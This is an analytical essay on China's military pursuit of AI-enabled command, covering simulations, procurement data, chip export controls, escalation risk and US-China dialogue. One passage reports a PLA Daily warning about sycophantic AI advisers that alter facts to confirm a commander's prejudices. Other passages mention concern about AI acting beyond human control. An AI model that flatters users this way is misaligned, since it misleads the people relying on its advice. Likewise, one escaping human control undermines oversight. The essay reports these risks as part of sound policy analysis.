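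The same exercises can help to build the command system. AI needs examples to learn from, and the PLA has almost no modern combat data of its own. When officers play against an AI system in a virtual battle, developers can use the results to improve the algorithm and run the battle again. Officers also learn how the system behaves, which they would need to know before trusting it in war. Chinese authors expect generative AI to be especially useful here.

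In simulated amphibious assaults, a Chinese command-support system made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and identified relevant information with more than 90% accuracy, according to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*. These results are promising because commanders need to find the right information quickly, but neither figure shows whether the decisions would have won the battle.

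An AI system can also learn the wrong lessons from a simulator. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argued that simulations lack the chaos of real combat and that tactics generated by an algorithm could fail against an enemy who does something unexpected. This is a particular problem for the PLA because the people who design its simulations have not fought a real war, so an AI system could become very good at winning the wars they imagine without being prepared for a real one.

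At least one prominent Chinese expert shares some of this doubt. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor who has held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) wrote that even artificial general intelligence could not grasp the practical side of war, and that AI must stay under human control.

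### What Chinese authors think stands in the way

Almost all the authors Nouwens consulted complained about data. The PLA lacks accurate, militarily relevant data for its algorithms, and its units' inconsistent standards make existing data hard to share. Some authors also worried that global datasets contain too little Chinese, noting that Chinese text makes up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's training data. Nouwens found this concern puzzling, since Beijing restricts access to ChatGPT. The shortage of military data is the more serious problem, because better Chinese language models would not fix it.

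The algorithms themselves are a second worry. Writers at the National Defense University described AI systems as black boxes with unpredictable blind spots, and thought the danger would grow as machines gained autonomy. They were most concerned about battles in which both sides use unmanned systems.

A command system would also be an attractive target if the whole force depended on one flow of data, because an enemy could disable much of the force by corrupting or interrupting that flow. Chinese authors call for better intrusion detection and authentication. Nouwens cited a 2021 IISS study that placed China in the second tier of cyber powers, partly because its core defences were weaker than those of the United States.

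The PLA also faces more ordinary obstacles. Its networks and equipment vary across the force, and ships at sea depend on radio and data links that make AI harder and more expensive to use. This fits Nouwens's earlier evidence that the PLA was behind schedule in networking its forces. One naval author wrote in 2019 that the funds available were "still extremely limited" and advised the navy to decide which ocean data it needed before paying to collect it. Another wanted commanders to learn more science and work in teams with scientists, and wanted their technical knowledge to count towards promotion.

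US chip controls do not appear in this list. Nouwens suggested that the subject may be too politically sensitive for Chinese authors to discuss, so their published worries may not cover all of the PLA's problems.

### Political control and DeepSeek's biases

The PLA needs a command system that works and also serves the party's aims. Some Chinese authors fear that foreign training data could introduce "preset political stances" into a model's advice. Others expect China and the West to develop different large models for command, so that a war would partly test which culture had produced the better model.

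A Chinese model might not solve this problem. Nouwens pointed to tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave hawkish foreign policy advice. If the PLA used such a model to support decisions, the model's recommendations might not match the party's strategy.

The tests support a narrower conclusion than her summary suggests. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, tested DeepSeek's V3 model, not R1, on more than 400 crisis scenarios. V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude but about as hawkish as Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama, so the tendency is not unique to Chinese models. All the models gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, so the results do not show that DeepSeek would push Chinese commanders towards aggression. They do show that models differ in how readily they recommend escalation,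 and that a military cannot assume an off-the-shelf model's advice will match its government's aims.

An AI adviser could also be too agreeable. In June 2026, Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* on a *PLA Daily* article about models that alter facts to suit their users. Its author feared that such a system would confirm a commander's prejudices and hide the alternatives. The risk seems greater in an army that prizes political loyalty, because its officers already have reasons to tell superiors what they want to hear.

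### AI as a check on disloyal officers

Nouwens also wrote that if corruption continues among senior officers, China's leaders could seek AI-enabled command "as a means to overcome potential disloyalty". She made this suggestion in the chapter's summary and did not develop it in the text. A system that turned a leader's orders directly into instructions for units could leave fewer officers in a position to delay or ignore those orders, though the leaders would then have to trust the engineers who built it.

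The purges have gone much further since she wrote. The Central Military Commission shrank from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People’s Liberation Army*. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* counts over 100 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared from public view since 2022.

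Disloyalty may not be the main problem. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examined the purged officers' biographies and found more support for a campaign against corruption, meant to prepare the PLA for combat, than for a factional struggle. Xi may doubt his officers' honesty and competence more than their obedience. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, whom Lim discusses, argue from procurement records that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

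Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the commission's newspaper is unlikely to announce that Xi distrusts his generals. Lim's stronger objection is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and an AI system that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Systems that work mainly from sensor data are less exposed to this problem. By that reasoning, purges would do less harm to automated air defence, which runs on radar data, than to an AI system for planning campaigns, which needs accurate information about which units can fight.

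## Disputes over China's progress, chip controls and the risk of escalation

Nouwens thinks that AI command is still far off and that outsiders cannot reliably measure the PLA's use of AI. Research since her chapter has revealed more about what the PLA wants to buy than about what it has put into service.

### What the 2020 contracts measure

Her main figures come from contracts that Chinese military buyers published between April and November 2020. AI made up 1.9% of these contracts overall, but 3.9% to 8.5% of those from each of the PLA's five services. The overall share is lower than any single service's share, so the total must include other buyers.

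*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered 18,354 public equipment contracts, of which the services awarded only 3,726. State-owned defence groups, regional theatre commands and research institutes awarded the rest, and they bought much less AI than the services did. The figures for these other buyers are the totals minus the services' contracts.

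| Buyer | Public equipment contracts | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 682 | 58 | 8.5% |
| Rocket Force | 69 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Air Force | 199 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Navy | 1,102 | 51 | 4.6% |
| Strategic Support Force | 1,674 | 65 | 3.9% |
| All five services | 3,726 | 188 | 5.0% |
| Other buyers | 14,628 | 155 | 1.1% |
| Total | 18,354 | 343 | 1.9% |

So 5% is a better figure than 1.9% for the PLA's own purchases. It is still rough, because the theatre commands and some of the institutes also belong to the PLA. The differences between services mean little where there are few contracts. One more AI contract would have raised the Rocket Force's share from 5.8% to about 7%.

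The definition of AI was also broad. Fedasiuk and his co-authors searched contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", then removed 180 of the 523 results by hand. They kept off-the-shelf drones, some of which may contain little AI. However, the PLA's most expensive AI projects are probably secret. The largest public AI contract with a stated price was worth only $3 million, and the average was $240,000.

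Fedasiuk and colleagues nonetheless estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. They applied the 1.9% share of contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion, as if it were a share of spending. If AI contracts were smaller than average, this method would overstate spending, and the actual figure could be below $1.6 billion.

About a third of the AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance, and very few were for command systems. In *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023), CSET found no significant buying of AI for command by either military, though it cautioned that its data and method might have missed some purchases. These findings fit Nouwens's view that AI command is a long way off, but the contracts are now six years old and date from the disruption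 of the pandemic.

### Requests for command software

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. This total is far higher than the 343 contracts from 2020, but it cannot show how fast demand grew, because it counts requests over two years rather than signed contracts over eight months. It also includes areas such as virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

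One PLA request called for software to help commanders plan responses to major events, and another for a tool to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. A third sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nouwens had written that existing research found few purchases of AI for battlefield command. These requests show that the PLA has gone beyond publishing essays on the subject and is asking companies for parts of an AI command system.

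Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA is testing many ideas cheaply to find out which work, and that this could speed up adoption. That is the best argument that Nouwens's timetable is too slow. But Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the requests led to working systems, or how well any such systems perform.

Contracts the PLA has awarded are stronger evidence, and they suggest its usual suppliers remain important. Of the 15 organisations that won the most AI-related contracts in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. In the 2020 data, most AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. Both findings can be true if many private firms win one or two contracts each while the state-owned groups win many.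 The barriers to private companies that Nouwens described to Congress in 2023 may therefore matter in AI as well as in shipbuilding and aircraft.

### What the PLA has put into use

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of PLA writing from January 2024 to July 2025, comes closest to separating how the PLA hopes to use AI from how it already does. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found reports from several parts of China of units using AI to manage logistics information, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found only concepts for using AI to speed up decisions or get groups of machines to work together.

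This supports Nouwens, but the lack of public examples is weaker evidence about command than it would be about logistics, because the PLA has good reason to hide software that picks targets and little reason to hide a smart warehouse. The PLA also displayed "unmanned intelligent" forces at its September 2025 parade, but a parade can show only that equipment exists, not that it can find a target while an enemy is jamming its signals.

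The PLA's ambitions for AI are much easier to document. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that 132 of about 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily* in 2023 dealt with AI. Decision-making was the most common of the four main uses he identified, with 40 articles. Some writers expected AI to develop in three stages, from advising commanders, to writing whole operational plans, to dominating decisions in battle. One argument for the last stage was that AI had already outscored most test-takers on the US bar exam. The exam is a poor guide to command because it has known answers and no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

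Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, did not find the PLA naive, since its writers discussed poor data, enemy deception and weapons that escape control at length. They still favoured AI because they expected it to create new forms of war in which many of these problems would no longer matter, much as the car ended London's problem with horse manure. Takagi compared this hope to the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win wars. The comparison is a useful warning about relying on one technology, but it does not show that AI will fail in narrower roles, since bombers proved useful even though the theory was wrong.

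Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that *PLA Daily* published a commentary in April 2026 citing the war in Iran and urging the PLA to integrate AI faster. Its author described the US-Israeli campaign as the first to use AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing the results. He or she put most weight on the PLA's situational awareness, including systems that track an enemy and predict its intentions.

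The commentary is evidence of urgency in Beijing but doesn't show what China can do. It still weakens one reason to expect that China will need a long time to develop the capability. Several of the Chinese writers Nouwens read were writing between 2019 and 2023, and at least one thought the technology was too immature for full-scale use. If the commentary is right about Iran, other armed forces have since shown that much of the technology works. But the PLA still has its own difficulties with data and networks.

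For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan and four other Asia-Pacific countries who had dealt directly with the PLA. They concluded that in wartime the PLA could struggle to find, attack and assess targets it had not planned for, a task AI is supposed to help with. Interviews cannot settle how the PLA would perform in a war, but this judgement from November 2026 gives little support to the idea that AI has already solved the PLA's command problems.

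The evidence so far supports Nouwens on a complete "command brain", but less clearly on smaller tools that combine sensor data or suggest plans. The PLA could bring these into service one at a time, and outsiders might not notice.

### Do chip controls slow military AI?

US export controls limit China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Nouwens noted that foreign analysts expect the controls to hinder AI command. Her Chinese sources do not discuss the subject, but the reason may be political, so their silence is weak evidence about whether those analysts are right. Her chapter gives no estimate of how much the controls have slowed the PLA's use of AI.

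She did suggest that researchers could make controls more precise by comparing Chinese writing on command systems with recent procurement records, which would help to identify technologies for the United States to restrict. Fedasiuk and his co-authors had already identified 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA, of which only 8% appeared on US export control and sanctions lists. One supplier of language software to the PLA used processors from Nvidia, the American chip company. Some Chinese firms also made a business of reselling foreign parts to sanctioned defence companies, so adding names to a list would not be enough without checks on resellers.

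Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, makes the fullest case for strict controls. He argues that US chips help the PLA in two ways:

- **Directly:** the PLA tries to buy US-designed chips for its own systems, probably through third-party distributors.
- **Through Chinese models:** companies such as DeepSeek train models on US chips, and the PLA then uses the models. DeepSeek's name appears repeatedly in PLA procurement documents.

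China cannot yet replace these chips with its own. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which he puts at less than 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on the history of export controls, attributes this partly to the controls, citing reports that they left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment, with severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips.

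Opponents reply that controls push China to become self-sufficient. Bresnick answers that Beijing is pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. It has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, while Chinese companies train models on US chips in other countries. Relaxing the controls would therefore give China better chips now without making it abandon its own industry. Bresnick's argument is persuasive about Beijing's intentions, but stricter controls could still bring Chinese chipmakers more customers and make them improve faster.

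Bresnick also acknowledges that large-scale smuggling evades the controls, and calls them a way to buy time. The US Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in government-authorised locations. The Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Wired-Gov, 2026) argues that restrictions on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

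Both sides may be right about different military uses. Bresnick accepts that many computer vision systems, which recognise objects in images, do not need advanced chips. A drone that identifies a ship could therefore work well on older hardware. Combining data from thousands of sensors or running large language models for many headquarters takes far more computing power. If chip controls slow the PLA at all, they should affect its command brain more than its drones.

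### A smaller gap between Chinese and American models

Nouwens's evidence on the quality of Chinese models has aged quickly. She cited Chinese researchers who wrote in 2023 that models from Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba were far behind ChatGPT. Chinese media presented DeepSeek's R1 as proof that China had caught up despite US restrictions, but she thought the model was too new for its military value to be judged. She also noted reports that DeepSeek had trained it partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

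By February 2026, Probasco and her co-authors considered China competitive with the United States in developing large language models. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, so the PLA could run one on its own computers without sending secrets to a company. A lack of capable language models is no longer a strong reason to think AI command is far away.

China's progress does not prove that chip controls have failed, because Chinese companies trained some of their models on US chips and might have caught up sooner without controls. A country can also have a good model but too few chips to run many copies of it at once. An army that wanted AI advice in every headquarters would need chips for all of them. General benchmarks do not test whether a model can interpret Chinese radar data or plan an amphibious landing.

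### Would AI command make war more likely?

Nouwens warned that AI command would probably increase the risk of escalation, because outsiders would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it had used. For example, if Chinese missile units suddenly moved during a crisis over Taiwan, US officials would have to ask whether Xi had ordered the move as a warning or as preparation for an attack. With AI command, they would also have to consider whether software had ordered it because of a faulty sensor report. If they could not tell, they might prepare for an attack, and the PLA might respond to those preparations.

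She made this argument in one sentence of her chapter's summary, without the comparison it needs between AI and human decision-making. The party's decisions are already secretive, and human officers also misread events. A system that identified aircraft more accurately than a tired officer could prevent some crises. The danger is greatest when machines act so quickly that leaders cannot correct or explain a mistake before the other side responds.

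China could also misread the United States. The PLA has asked for software that gathers news and social media posts, tracks international events and predicts what will happen next. Probasco and her co-authors argue that if Beijing comes to rely on such tools, the United States may have to rethink how it signals its intentions. The software might classify a naval deployment meant as a limited warning as the start of an attack. The PLA has also requested systems to make deepfakes, and Bresnick thinks that using these alongside AI decision aids could cause miscalculation. Fabricated videos could, for example, end up in the data that such tools collect.

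Studies differ on how much Chinese authors worry about the risk of escalation. In a RAND study, Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control. Takagi found articles warning that unmanned weapons could strike first by accident and that battles could move faster than political leaders could decide. Their sources may explain much of the difference, since Takagi read a newspaper's articles on military theory while the RAND team relied heavily on academic journals. Some authors in the RAND sample did warn that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, but the phrase evidently means the United States, so their warning was more about American AI than China's.

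Chinese and American positions are closest on nuclear weapons. The Academy of Military Science researchers whom Nouwens cites wanted people to keep control of them, and in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use them. That agreement leaves much uncovered, including the risk that a leader orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported an incoming attack. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no dedicated set of rules for combining AI with nuclear weapons and said existing efforts had concentrated on human control of nuclear decisions. States could adapt broader initiatives on military AI, but SIPRI did not expect this to be simple.

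### Talks between China and the United States

Nouwens's chapter does not propose talks or rules to reduce the risk, but other specialists do. Some of them take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. Sisson, a member of the US delegation, describes the dialogue in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* and has ranked by priority the military uses of AI that the United States and China should try to govern. In her reply in the same publication, Xiao (2025) agreed that both countries had a special responsibility but said that their rivalry made genuine dialogue difficult.

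They may also disagree about what the rules should rest on. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found in *China and the Ethics of Military AI* that Chinese debate favours ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty over universal ones. A broad statement of shared values could therefore be harder to negotiate than a limited agreement about a particular system. Similarly, Yang reported in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a lecture at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue instead.

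Probasco and her co-authors also doubt that Washington and Beijing will make binding commitments. They recommend talks on AI decision aids that could lead to minimum technical standards and shared norms for their use. Such standards might make the software less likely to fail, but US officials would still not know whether a person or a machine had ordered a missile unit to move. Nouwens's concern would therefore remain unless each side also disclosed which decisions it left to machines.
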